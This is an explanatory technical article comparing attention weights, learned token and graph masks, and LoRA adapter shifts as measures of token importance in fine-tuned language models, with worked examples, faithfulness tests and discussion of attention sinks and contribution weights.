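# Comparing attention weights, learned masks and adapter shifts as explanations of token importance

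## Three signals that answer three different questions

Token importance is the degree to which a language model's output depends on a particular piece of its input. It must be defined for a specific output and a specific model. A word that determines whether a model classifies a film review as positive may not affect the language in which the same model continues the review. Further training may also make a previously minor word very important.

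Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a model with little compute. Researchers can use three signals to explain a model fine-tuned this way: how much attention a token receives inside the network, whether a trained mask keeps or deletes the token, and how far the LoRA adapter moves the token's internal representation. *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals* (Wang, Chen and Kabir, 2025) compares all three on one fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. More than one signal is useful because a person auditing a fine-tuned model needs to know both which tokens the model relies on and which tokens the training affected, and these may not be the same tokens.

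### Tokens, hidden states and attention

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers at every position. The running total at a given position and layer is that position's hidden state, often called the residual stream. The hidden state initially reflects only the token at its position, but in higher layers it also carries information from other tokens. The model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token or, if it is a classifier, for every label.

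Attention heads are the parts that move material between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a head as reading from the hidden states of the visible positions and writing to the current one. To do this the head multiplies hidden states x by three matrices that it acquired in training:

- the query, qᵢ = Wq xᵢ, comes from the position i that the head is updating;
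- the key, kⱼ = Wk xⱼ, comes from each visible position j, for comparison with the query;
- the value, vⱼ = Wv xⱼ, is the content that position j can pass on.

The attention weight of position j is then

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

and the head's output is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and m runs over all visible positions. The formula goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer architecture. The exponential-and-divide step, known as softmax, turns any set of scores into positive shares that sum to one. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. In models such as BERT, an older design for analysing text, it can draw on the whole sentence.

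Each attention weight is specific to one head, one layer and one pair of positions. A network with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 1,024 weights for each pair, so anyone who reports "the attention" on a token has averaged over heads or picked some of them.

### Fine-tuning and the LoRA update

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task. In its ordinary form it changes every weight in the network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training only a small addition to selected matrices:

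W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the original matrix. B is tall and narrow, with r columns, and A is short and wide, with r rows. The rank r is a small number such as 4 or 16, and α is a constant that scales the addition. If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 together have 65,536, or 0.4 percent of that number. With GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

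For an input x, the matrix now produces W₀x + (α/r)BAx. The adapter's contribution is a separate term, which makes LoRA unusually convenient for studying what fine-tuning did. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing for any token before training. Because W₀ stays frozen, switching the adapter off restores the original network exactly. A researcher can therefore run the same sentence through the base model (adapter off) and the adapted model (adapter on) and compare the results token by token.

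A token's adapter shift is how much the adapter changes the token's representation. One can measure it at a single matrix, as the length of (α/r)BAx, or across the whole hidden state, as the length of the difference between the adapted and base models' hidden states. These two quantities generally differ, because the adapter's changes in one layer alter the inputs to every layer above it, although *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) treats them as equal.

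Hu and colleagues also examined a rank-4 update to one query matrix in the middle of GPT-3. The update amplified directions that W₀ already contained but did not emphasise, by a factor of about 21. This result comes from one matrix in one model, but it suggests that fine-tuning often works by strengthening something the base model already represented weakly, and not only by adding something new.

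### Masks over tokens and over graphs

A mask is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one per token, where 1 leaves the token in place and 0 hides it. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) replace each embedding xᵢ with zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b, where zᵢ is the mask value and b is a filler vector that stands in for a hidden token. They then train a small helper network to hide as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same. The result is a preserving mask, which selects a small set of tokens that is enough to keep the output. A deleting, or counterfactual, mask selects a small set of tokens whose removal changes the output. The two masks can select different tokens. For example, if either of two damning words in a review is enough to keep the model's prediction negative, a preserving mask can select just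 one of them, but a deleting mask has to select both.

Sometimes the input is a knowledge graph, a collection of things (nodes) and relations between them (edges). A language model takes in text, so the researcher first writes the graph out in lines such as "Samtools takes an alignment file as input". A mask over the graph assigns a number to each node, and often to each edge. Setting a node to 0 deletes it from the graph, and the researcher writes out what remains as a new, shorter text. This removes every mention of the node, along with the relations that depended on it. A node mask is therefore coarser than a token mask, because a tool's name may be several tokens long and occur in several lines. Wang and colleagues use masks of this kind on a small graph of bioinformatics tools.

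### One sentence, three answers

Attention weights show where a head reads from. They describe a step inside the network and do not refer to any particular output. A mask shows which tokens are sufficient or necessary for a chosen output, so its meaning depends on that output. An adapter shift shows which tokens the model processes differently because of fine-tuning. It compares two models, so a token can be vital to both and still have almost no shift.

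Suppose we fine-tune a general language model with LoRA on film reviews to label sentences as positive or negative. It gives "The wooden acting was terrible" a 0.97 probability of being negative. The figures below are invented for illustration. The attention weights come from one head at the last position, and the adapter shift is the length of (α/r)BAx relative to that of W₀x at one value matrix in an early layer.

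| Token | Attention weight | Preserving mask | Adapter shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| wooden | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| acting | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| was | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| terrible | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

A different token scores highest in each column, and each result is correct for what that column measures. The head places most of its attention weight on "The". This pattern is common. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) shows heads in Llama-3.1-8B that put a large share of their attention on the first token, although that token adds very little to the attention layer's output. Such a token is called an attention sink.

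The mask keeps "terrible" because that word alone is enough for a negative verdict. Its adapter shift is small because the base model already treated the word as negative before it was trained on film reviews. "Wooden" has a large shift because it mostly describes furniture in general text, and the model learned from the reviews to treat it as a criticism. The mask drops "wooden" because the verdict on this sentence would be negative without it.

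The tokens a mask keeps may be enough to produce the model's answer, but they may not be all the tokens the model used. De Cao and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that decides whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient input returns a single 8, because a lone 8 yields the same answer as the full sequence. But the network is right more than 99 percent of the time, so it must count both digits.

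### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that a person finds it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction and warns that it is dangerous to run the two together. "Terrible" would strike most readers as the obvious reason for a negative verdict, but this is a fact about readers. De Cao and colleagues make the same point about human annotations: they show which words people consider relevant, and a model may rely on others. (The word "faithfulness" has other uses too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on hallucination uses it for whether an output is true to the user's input.)

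Researchers usually check faithfulness with a deletion test. They remove tokens, run the model again, and measure how the output changes. Without "wooden", the probability of a negative label falls from 0.97 to 0.96, so that token's measured effect is 0.01. The method is simple, but a sentence with missing tokens may be unlike anything in the training data.

*ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), defines two measures that apply the test to a set of tokens. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for its original label when the set is removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only the set remains. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" misleads many readers, because a low value means that the tokens do suffice. When a signal gives every token a graded score, DeYoung and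 colleagues rank the tokens and use the top ones as the set.

If the set contains only "terrible", the word the mask ranks highest, the remaining text, "The wooden acting was", still has a 0.76 probability of being negative, so comprehensiveness is 0.97 − 0.76 = 0.21. "Terrible" alone gets 0.94, so sufficiency is 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03. If the set contains both "wooden" and "terrible", the remaining text, "The acting was", gets 0.51, and comprehensiveness rises to 0.46. This is more than twice the sum of the two words' separate effects, because when only one is removed, the other still supports the negative prediction.

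For models that write text instead of choosing a label, Cunningham and Muça Cirone replace the label's probability in both measures with perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts a text.

DeYoung and colleagues' results show that a method can score high on plausibility and low on faithfulness. They compared attention with two other ways of scoring tokens: gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in an embedding, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the passages that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. But its comprehensiveness, averaged over several deletion rates, was only 0.129, against 0.187 for LIME. Attention agreed best with people on five of the benchmark's seven datasets but had lower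 comprehensiveness than both rivals on all seven. These classifiers had an attention layer on top of another network, so the results do not apply directly to the attention heads in a modern language model. There is also no agreed metric for faithfulness, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, and comprehensiveness is one reasonable measure among several.

This measure also suits masks better than adapter shifts. The top token by adapter shift in the example is "wooden", which has a comprehensiveness of 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.23 (the word alone gets 0.74), so it explains the verdict poorly. But adapter shift measures what fine-tuning changed, and checking that requires running the base model as well. Suppose "wooden" alone gets 0.52 with the adapter off. Then fine-tuning raised the word's score by 0.22, a real change that did not show up in the first deletion test because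 "terrible" already determined the verdict.

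## What attention weights measure and what they miss

The common ways of combining a model's many attention weights into one number per token can put the same tokens in different orders.

### From many weights to one number per token

The weights of one head form a square table called the attention matrix. Row i shows how position i divides its attention, and column j shows how much token j receives from each position. To explain a single prediction, researchers usually read the last position's row in a model that generates text, or the row of a special classification token in a model such as BERT. To measure how much attention a token receives overall, they add up its column.

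Column sums are higher for early tokens in a text generator because more positions can attend to them. In a four-token text, if a head spreads each position's attention evenly over the tokens that position can attend to, the first token's sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 and the last token's is only 0.25. Cunningham and Muça Cirone divide each sum by the number of positions that can attend to the token. This lowers the first token's score to 0.52, which is still about twice the last token's 0.25.

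Combining heads raises a similar problem, because the ranking of tokens depends on the rule used. Suppose one head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Averaging the heads ranks the middle token first (0.4 against 0.3 for the others), but taking the maximum ranks it last (0.4 against 0.5). Averaging also counts every head equally, however little it affects the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount an experiment in which Michel and colleagues (2019) tested BERT's 144 heads by removing them and found that most contributed very little. Some methods avoid a fixed rule by training another model to turn attention patterns into importance scores.

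Layers are harder to combine, because the hidden states entering a higher layer already mix information from several tokens. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, traces attention back to the input by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. It first averages each matrix with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection, which carries each hidden state past the attention heads and keeps it at its own position.

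*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) treats each attention matrix separately as a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current location. A walker at position i moves to position j with probability aᵢⱼ. If the walker starts at a random position, the probability that it is at position j after one step is the sum of column j divided by the number of tokens. After many steps, these probabilities settle at fixed values, called TokenRank. A token scores high if it receives attention from tokens that also receive a lot of attention. Google's PageRank ranks web pages on the same principle. Both methods add an occasional jump to a random location, which guarantees that the probabilities settle at the same values wherever the walk starts.

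A small invented network with two layers, one head per layer and three input tokens shows how much these choices matter. The attention rows for the three positions are (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) in layer 1, and (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in layer 2.

| Way of combining the weights | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, last position's row | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
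| Layer 2, column average | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Layer 2, TokenRank with 15% random jumps | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Both layers multiplied, last position | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rollout, last position | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Each of the three tokens ranks first under at least one method. Rollout ranks token 3 first because it assumes, by convention rather than from measurements of the network, that half of every hidden state stays at its own position in each layer.

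Erel and colleagues tested TokenRank on image classifiers. They hid a growing share of image patches from the attention heads, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how fast accuracy fell on 5,000 images. Their score is the area under the accuracy curve, so a lower number means a better ranking. With the DINOv2 models, TokenRank scored 0.64, column sums 0.71 and random choice 0.89. With the ViT models, TokenRank did only slightly better than column sums, scoring 0.26 against 0.27.

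These results may not hold for text generators. In the image models, every position can attend to every other, but the first token of a text generator can attend only to itself, so a random walk that reaches it can leave only by a random jump. Without jumps, the first token would have a TokenRank of 1 and all others 0. If jumps are allowed, how far it ranks above the others depends heavily on the jump probability the analyst chooses.

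### The debate of 2019 and later proofs

By 2019, researchers commonly presented attention weights as explanations of which inputs mattered to a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes their models as BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions, with an added attention layer. The tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

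Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which come from deleting one token at a time. The rankings often correlated only weakly. They also reasoned that different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test this, they shuffled the attention weights in trained models, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small tolerance. They found many such alternatives.

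Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the effect of individual weights more directly. They set the largest attention weights in trained text classifiers to zero, measured how much the output changed and how often the model's decision flipped, and compared the change in output with the change from zeroing randomly chosen weights. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but gradient-based rankings often predicted those effects better than the size of the weights did. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their conclusion is milder than Jain and Wallace's and rests on a deletion test rather than on agreement between methods.

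Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights of a finished model without retraining it, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. *Attention is not not Explanation* also proposes three other checks:

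- give every token the same weight, to see whether the task needs attention at all;
- retrain the model from several random starting points, to see how much its attention varies anyway;
- freeze the learned weights and place them in a simpler network, to see whether they carry useful information.

According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. This undercuts the claim that any pattern would do, but does not prove that the learned pattern is a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the term, and that attention could be one valid explanation among several.

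The equal-weights check also limits how widely the original findings apply. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) compares ordinary models with models that must attend equally to every token. On film reviews, the restriction made no substantial difference to performance. If a classifier does not need its attention layer, altering the weights would be expected to leave its predictions unchanged, but the same might not hold for translation. Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients has a separate weakness, because it treats the other measures as the standard. Neely and colleagues (2021) later argued that agreement between explanation methods should not count as evidence unless the correct answer is known.

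Alternative weights also exist because different weights on the same value vectors can give the same output. If three tokens have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their value vectors, attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) builds on a 2020 result by Brunner and colleagues to show that infinitely many sets of weights produce the same head output once the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one. For value vectors of 128 numbers, a common length, this is true of any input of 130 tokens or more.

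Naim and Asher propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. On four text-classification datasets, the remaining part gave almost the same predictions as the original weights. This remaining part can include negative weights, although they claim it is always a set of non-negative shares. For example, if three tokens have values of 1, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their procedure returns 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

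Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, approached the question with proofs. They studied a text classifier with a single attention layer and derived formulas for the explanations that gradients and LIME would give. With one head, the gradient for token t is

aₜ [Wvᵀw + (w·(vₜ − v̄)) Wkᵀq / √d]

where w is the classifier's final layer and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention it receives. LIME's score for a token that occurs once is approximately

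(3/2) (aₜ w·vₜ − a′ w·v′)

where a′ and v′ belong to the filler that LIME puts in the token's place.

Attention is a factor in both formulas, which explains why it sometimes correlates with the other methods. But both formulas include the value vector and the final layer, which attention weights leave out. If w·vₜ is zero, what the head reads from token t has no effect on the final layer's output, however much attention the token receives. Attention weights also cannot be negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against the predicted label. In one sentiment example, both the average and the maximum over heads ranked "popular" as the most important word, but no other method did.

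The proofs cover a single layer without a skip connection around attention, and the formula for LIME is an approximation for long documents. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models.

### Value vectors and contribution weights

In a deep network it is hard to follow each token all the way to the final layer, but one can measure what it adds to the output of each attention layer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights do this. Let ṽⱼ be token j's projected value, which is its value vector after the layer's output matrix has converted it to the size of the hidden state. The output of a head at a given position is

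o = Σⱼ aⱼṽⱼ

Taking the dot product of both sides with o gives ‖o‖² = Σⱼ aⱼ(o·ṽⱼ). Dividing by ‖o‖² then splits the output into one share per token:

cⱼ = aⱼ(o·ṽⱼ) / ‖o‖² = aⱼ · (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, ṽⱼ)

A token's contribution to a head's output o is its attention weight, times the length of its projected value relative to the length of o, times the cosine of the angle between that value and o. The contributions of all tokens add up to 1. The same formula works for all the heads of a layer together if o is their combined output.

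| Token | Attention weight | Projected value | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.20 | (1, 0) | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.10 | (3, 1) | 0.54 |

In this example the output is 0.70(0.1, 0) + 0.20(1, 0) + 0.10(3, 1) = (0.57, 0.10), and its squared length is 0.335. Token 3 contributes 0.10 × (0.57 × 3 + 0.10 × 1) / 0.335 = 0.54. Ranking the tokens by contribution reverses their ranking by attention, because token 1 receives most of the attention but its value vector is close to zero.

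Unlike attention weights, contributions can be negative. If two tokens have values of 1 and −1 and attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the output is 0.6. As fractions of that output, their contributions are 1.33 and −0.33, because the second token reduces it. A LoRA adapter on the value matrix can change the contributions in a layer without changing that layer's attention weights.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu). They compared four scores:

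1. the attention weight alone;
2. the attention weight times the length of the projected value;
3. the same product divided by the length of the layer's output;
4. the size of the contribution weight, ignoring its sign.

For each score, the test ranks the tokens in every layer and sets the projected values of a growing share of them to zero, starting from the top or from the bottom. The tokens stay in the input, so the test measures the effect of stopping attention from carrying a token's content to other positions, which is not the same as deleting the word from the text.

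Attention alone performed worst. Including the length of the value improved the ranking, dividing by the output's length improved it slightly more, and contribution weights performed best. Adding direction produced the largest gain. This order held for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone plot the changes in perplexity without tabulating them, so the size of the gaps is less clear than the order. With Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights also preserved accuracy on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks at higher removal rates than the other scores. This advantage shrank when tokens were ranked across all layers at once instead of layer by layer.

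In a separate analysis of Llama-3.1-8B on web text, attention weights explained only 5.5 percent of the variance in contribution weights across all tokens. When the first token of each text was excluded, attention alone explained 45 percent, attention multiplied by length explained 58 percent, and attention multiplied by direction explained 83 percent. Attention is therefore a fair but incomplete guide to what most tokens contribute, and a very poor one for the first token.

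Contribution weights still describe an attention layer's output, not the model's prediction. A token may supply most of that output, but in a direction that later layers do not use. Lopardo and colleagues identified the same limitation for attention.

### Attention sinks

The first token accounts for so much of the discrepancy because it is usually an attention sink. In Llama-3.1-8B it received 71 percent of the attention on average but accounted for only 14 percent of the contribution. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model the shares were 63 and 24 percent. Cunningham and Muça Cirone print the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter one, so one of those two rows may be a copying error.

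The older explanation is that sinks absorb surplus attention. A head's weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it. Its value vector is short, so a head that attends mostly to it produces an output close to zero.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also actively suppress information. They found that the first token's projected value points partly away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The other tokens' values have an average cosine of about +0.2 with one another. They hypothesize that a head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, whose values add up because they point in a similar direction, and that the sink's value cancels some of this unwanted sum.

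In a test of this idea, gradually shrinking the sink's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B steadily raised the model's perplexity on 128 web texts. If the sink only absorbed unneeded attention, removing its small value vector should have made little difference. Setting the vector to zero also moved the outputs of weakly active heads towards the direction that the other tokens share, as the hypothesis predicts.

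They also offer weaker evidence. The output of a head is shortest when the sink takes somewhat less than all of the attention, and they attribute this to the opposing directions. But the same thing happens when the sink's value is at right angles to the others. If the other tokens' combined value has length 1 and the sink's has length 0.3, the output is shortest when the sink receives 92 percent of the attention. A cosine of −0.2 only moves that point to 88 percent. The case for suppression therefore rests on the measured directions and on the experiment that shrank the vector. The result of that experiment could also be explained by the sink supplying a roughly constant vector that later layers depend on.

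Sinks also complicate the ICML removal test. In the main results, Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected sinks from removal, identifying them by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the marker that opens each text. When they lifted this protection in an appendix, the sinks were removed first under the attention-based rankings and the models collapsed at once, while contribution weights gave a smoother decline.

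Cunningham and Muça Cirone read the collapse as a failure of attention weights, because the weights rank a structural token highly as if it were meaningful. Yet comprehensiveness is highest when removing the top-ranked tokens does the most damage, so by that definition attention scores best on this version of the test. Leaving out sinks makes sense for finding which words influenced an answer, but not for finding which positions the model cannot run without.

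### Why late layers are a poor guide to input tokens

Contribution weights account for what a position passes on, but they do not show where that information came from. In the invented two-layer network, the last position gives 80 percent of its layer-2 attention to position 2. In layer 1, position 2 gave 90 percent of its attention to token 1. Much of what the last position receives from position 2 may therefore have come from token 1, even though a chart of layer-2 attention would highlight token 2.

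The mixing grows with every layer, but it does not erase the original tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues, cited in *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025), found that a position keeps more of its own hidden state than it takes from the others. *NormXLogit* uses this finding by applying a model's final classification layer to the last hidden state at every position and treating the resulting score for the predicted label as the importance of the token there.

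One of their models was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA to classify film reviews. Deleting the tokens that this method ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.26 for random deletion. The three gradient methods they tried scored between 0.22 and 0.24, below random deletion. The late hidden states must therefore retain some information about their own tokens. But the margin over random deletion is modest, and in a text generator a late position also reflects the words before it.

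Rollout is meant to correct for mixing, but it uses only attention weights and a fixed weight for the residual connection. It ignores value vectors and the feed-forward layers that transform each hidden state between attention layers. Using only the first layer's attention weights avoids mixing, because each position in that layer's input still represents a single token, but later layers can change or discard the first layer's output.

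## How masks over tokens and graph nodes are learned

A mask over the input avoids the mixing problem because it hides tokens before the first layer, and researchers judge it by the last layer's output. That output reflects the effects of value vectors, feed-forward layers and residual connections. A good mask is hard to find because a sentence of 25 tokens has about 33.5 million possible masks. Researchers therefore usually train the mask values by gradient descent, the method of small corrections that also trains the network itself.

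### Two objectives with opposite readings

Let zᵢ be the probability that the mask keeps token i, x̂ the masked input and f the model. A preserving mask solves this problem:

minimise the number of tokens kept, subject to D(f(x) ‖ f(x̂)) ≤ m

D measures how far the model's output on the masked input departs from its original output. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The margin m sets how much departure the researcher will accept. A deleting mask solves a different problem:

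minimise the number of tokens hidden, subject to P(y | x̂) ≤ t

Here y is the label the model originally chose, and t is a target below its original probability.

The first problem penalizes every kept token, so training keeps a token only if it is needed for the output, and a high zᵢ means the token is important. The second problem penalizes every hidden token, so training hides only the tokens that must be hidden to change the output. A high zᵢ then means the token is dispensable, because it can stay without preventing the change.

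Suppose the deleting mask must lower the probability of a negative label below 0.6 for the invented review "The wooden acting was terrible". Hiding "terrible" alone leaves the probability at 0.76, but hiding "wooden" as well lowers it to 0.51.

| Token | Kept by preserving mask | Kept by deleting mask |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| wooden | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| acting | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| was | 0.01 | 0.98 |
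| terrible | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A value of 0.98 marks the most important word in one column and the least important in the other. If the deleting mask instead stores the probability of deletion, its high values mark important words. A chart of mask values is therefore ambiguous unless it is labelled with both the objective and the meaning of 1.

There are two common ways to handle the constraint. DiffMask, the method of De Cao and colleagues, minimises the number of kept tokens plus λ(D − m), where the multiplier λ rises while D exceeds the margin m and falls once D is below it. The simpler alternative is to fix a weight β in advance and minimise D plus β times the number of kept tokens.

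### Making a yes-or-no choice trainable

Gradient descent adjusts a mask value based on how a slight change in it would change the loss. If the value only determines whether a token or node is kept or hidden, a slight change usually leaves that choice, and therefore the loss, unchanged. One way around this is REINFORCE, which samples many masks and raises the probability of those that score well. It works with any loss, but its gradient estimates are noisy.

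Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, describe a smoother alternative. For a single token it works as follows:

1. Give the token a trainable number, log α, which can take any value.
2. Draw U at random between 0 and 1 and compute the logistic noise L = log U − log(1 − U).
3. Keep the token if log α + L is above zero. This happens with probability α/(1 + α).
4. Replace that hard threshold with a smooth curve, s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log α + L)/τ)).

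The result s is a binary Concrete variable. Because the noise does not depend on α, the gradient can pass from the loss through s to log α. The logistic noise is the difference between two draws from a Gumbel distribution, so the method is also called Gumbel-sigmoid.

The temperature τ controls how close s comes to 0 or 1. Suppose log α is 1, so the token has a 0.73 chance of staying, and U is 0.2. Then L is −1.39 and log α + L is −0.39, which makes s 0.40 at τ = 1 and 0.13 at τ = 0.2. The chance that s exceeds one half is 0.73 at every temperature. Lower temperatures push s towards 0 or 1, but at τ = 0 the threshold is hard again and the gradient disappears. For a single gate, Maddison and colleagues show that the values do not cluster in the middle at temperatures of 1 or less.

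A gate of this kind never reaches exactly zero. A token with a gate of 0.001 still leaves a trace of its embedding in the input, and the network might be able to use it. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, solved this problem for a different purpose, removing weights from a network during training. They stretch the variable to a range that extends beyond 0 and 1, then clip it:

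s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ, z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

with γ below 0 and ζ above 1. The result is the Hard Concrete distribution. DiffMask uses τ = 0.2, γ = −0.2 and ζ = 1, so it produces exact zeros but no exact ones. In the example, s = 0.13 becomes −0.05 after stretching and 0 after clipping, which hides the token completely.

The stretch also makes it possible to count kept tokens smoothly. The probability that a gate is not zero is

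P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − τ log(−γ/ζ))

where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). The sum of these probabilities over all tokens is the expected number of tokens that the mask does not fully hide. This is the L0 penalty. It changes smoothly with log α, so training can reduce it by gradient descent.

A chart can therefore show any of several values for the same trained gate. With log α = 1 and DiffMask's settings, the original yes-or-no choice is "yes" with probability 0.73, the L0 formula gives a 0.79 probability that the gate is non-zero, and the noise-free gate that Louizos and colleagues use after training is 0.68. De Cao and colleagues report the probability of a non-zero gate, since any non-zero value leaks some information.

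A simpler penalty, L1, is the sum of the mask values. It is the same for ten tokens at 0.1 as for one token at 1, although the first mask hides nothing. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, raise this objection for images, where training can reduce the L1 penalty by dimming the whole picture. They instead penalise masks whose values do not follow a target distribution concentrated near 0 and 1.

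A good relaxation often fails to find the smallest mask, even for short sentences and a small network. De Cao and colleagues compared learned masks with an exhaustive search on a small sentiment classifier, using sentences of up to 25 words and fitting each mask separately. Hard Concrete gates reached an optimal mask for 33 percent of sentences and REINFORCE for 9 percent. Token-level F1 against the search results, averaged over sentences, was 81 percent for the gates and 74 percent for REINFORCE.

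### One mask per input, or one network for all inputs

The most direct approach fits a separate mask to each input. It needs no training set, but the researcher has to run the optimisation again for every explanation. It is also prone to what De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias, in which a token may turn out to be removable even though the model used it. They found this with their network that compares the number of 8s and 1s, and with a BERT model that finds answers in a passage. For the BERT model, the smallest sufficient input they found was little more than the answer itself, without the question. The model returns the answer when given nothing else, but that does not show that it ignores the question when given the full text.

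DiffMask trains one network to predict masks for a whole dataset, an approach known as amortisation. At each layer, a small classifier takes a token's embedding and hidden state and predicts whether to keep or hide the token. The mask for a given depth hides a token if any classifier up to that depth predicts that it should be hidden. To hide a token safely, the classifier must detect from the hidden state that the token is irrelevant, using a rule that works across the dataset.

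Comparing masks across layers shows when the model has enough information to tell which tokens matter. In the digit task, the embeddings alone do not contain enough information to identify the digits the model has to compare, so the mask keeps every digit. After the next layer, which has combined each digit with the query, the mask keeps all the 8s and 1s and hides the rest. In a question about where a football team practised, the mask did not drop the irrelevant "Santa Clara Marriott" until layers 13 to 16 of 24.

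De Cao and colleagues then trained masks for a 12-layer BERT sentiment model. Hiding 46 percent of the input tokens did not lower its F1 score, which went from 37.9 to 38.3 percent. They also trained masks over hidden states. The markers that BERT places at the start and end of a text were unnecessary as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important, because the model gathers information there. A statement that a token "matters" should therefore specify whether it refers to the input token or to its position inside the network, and the same applies to statements about attention sinks.

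In *VISION DIFFMASK*, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to a transformer that classifies images. They compared it on the CIFAR-10 image set with attention rollout, the gradient-based method Grad-CAM, and a method by Chefer and colleagues (2021) that traces the output back through the layers. To score the methods, they removed image patches in order of importance, measured the KL divergence from the original output, and calculated the areas under the resulting curves.

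| Method | Least important patches first (lower is better) | Most important patches first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision DiffMask | 17.4 | 39.3 |
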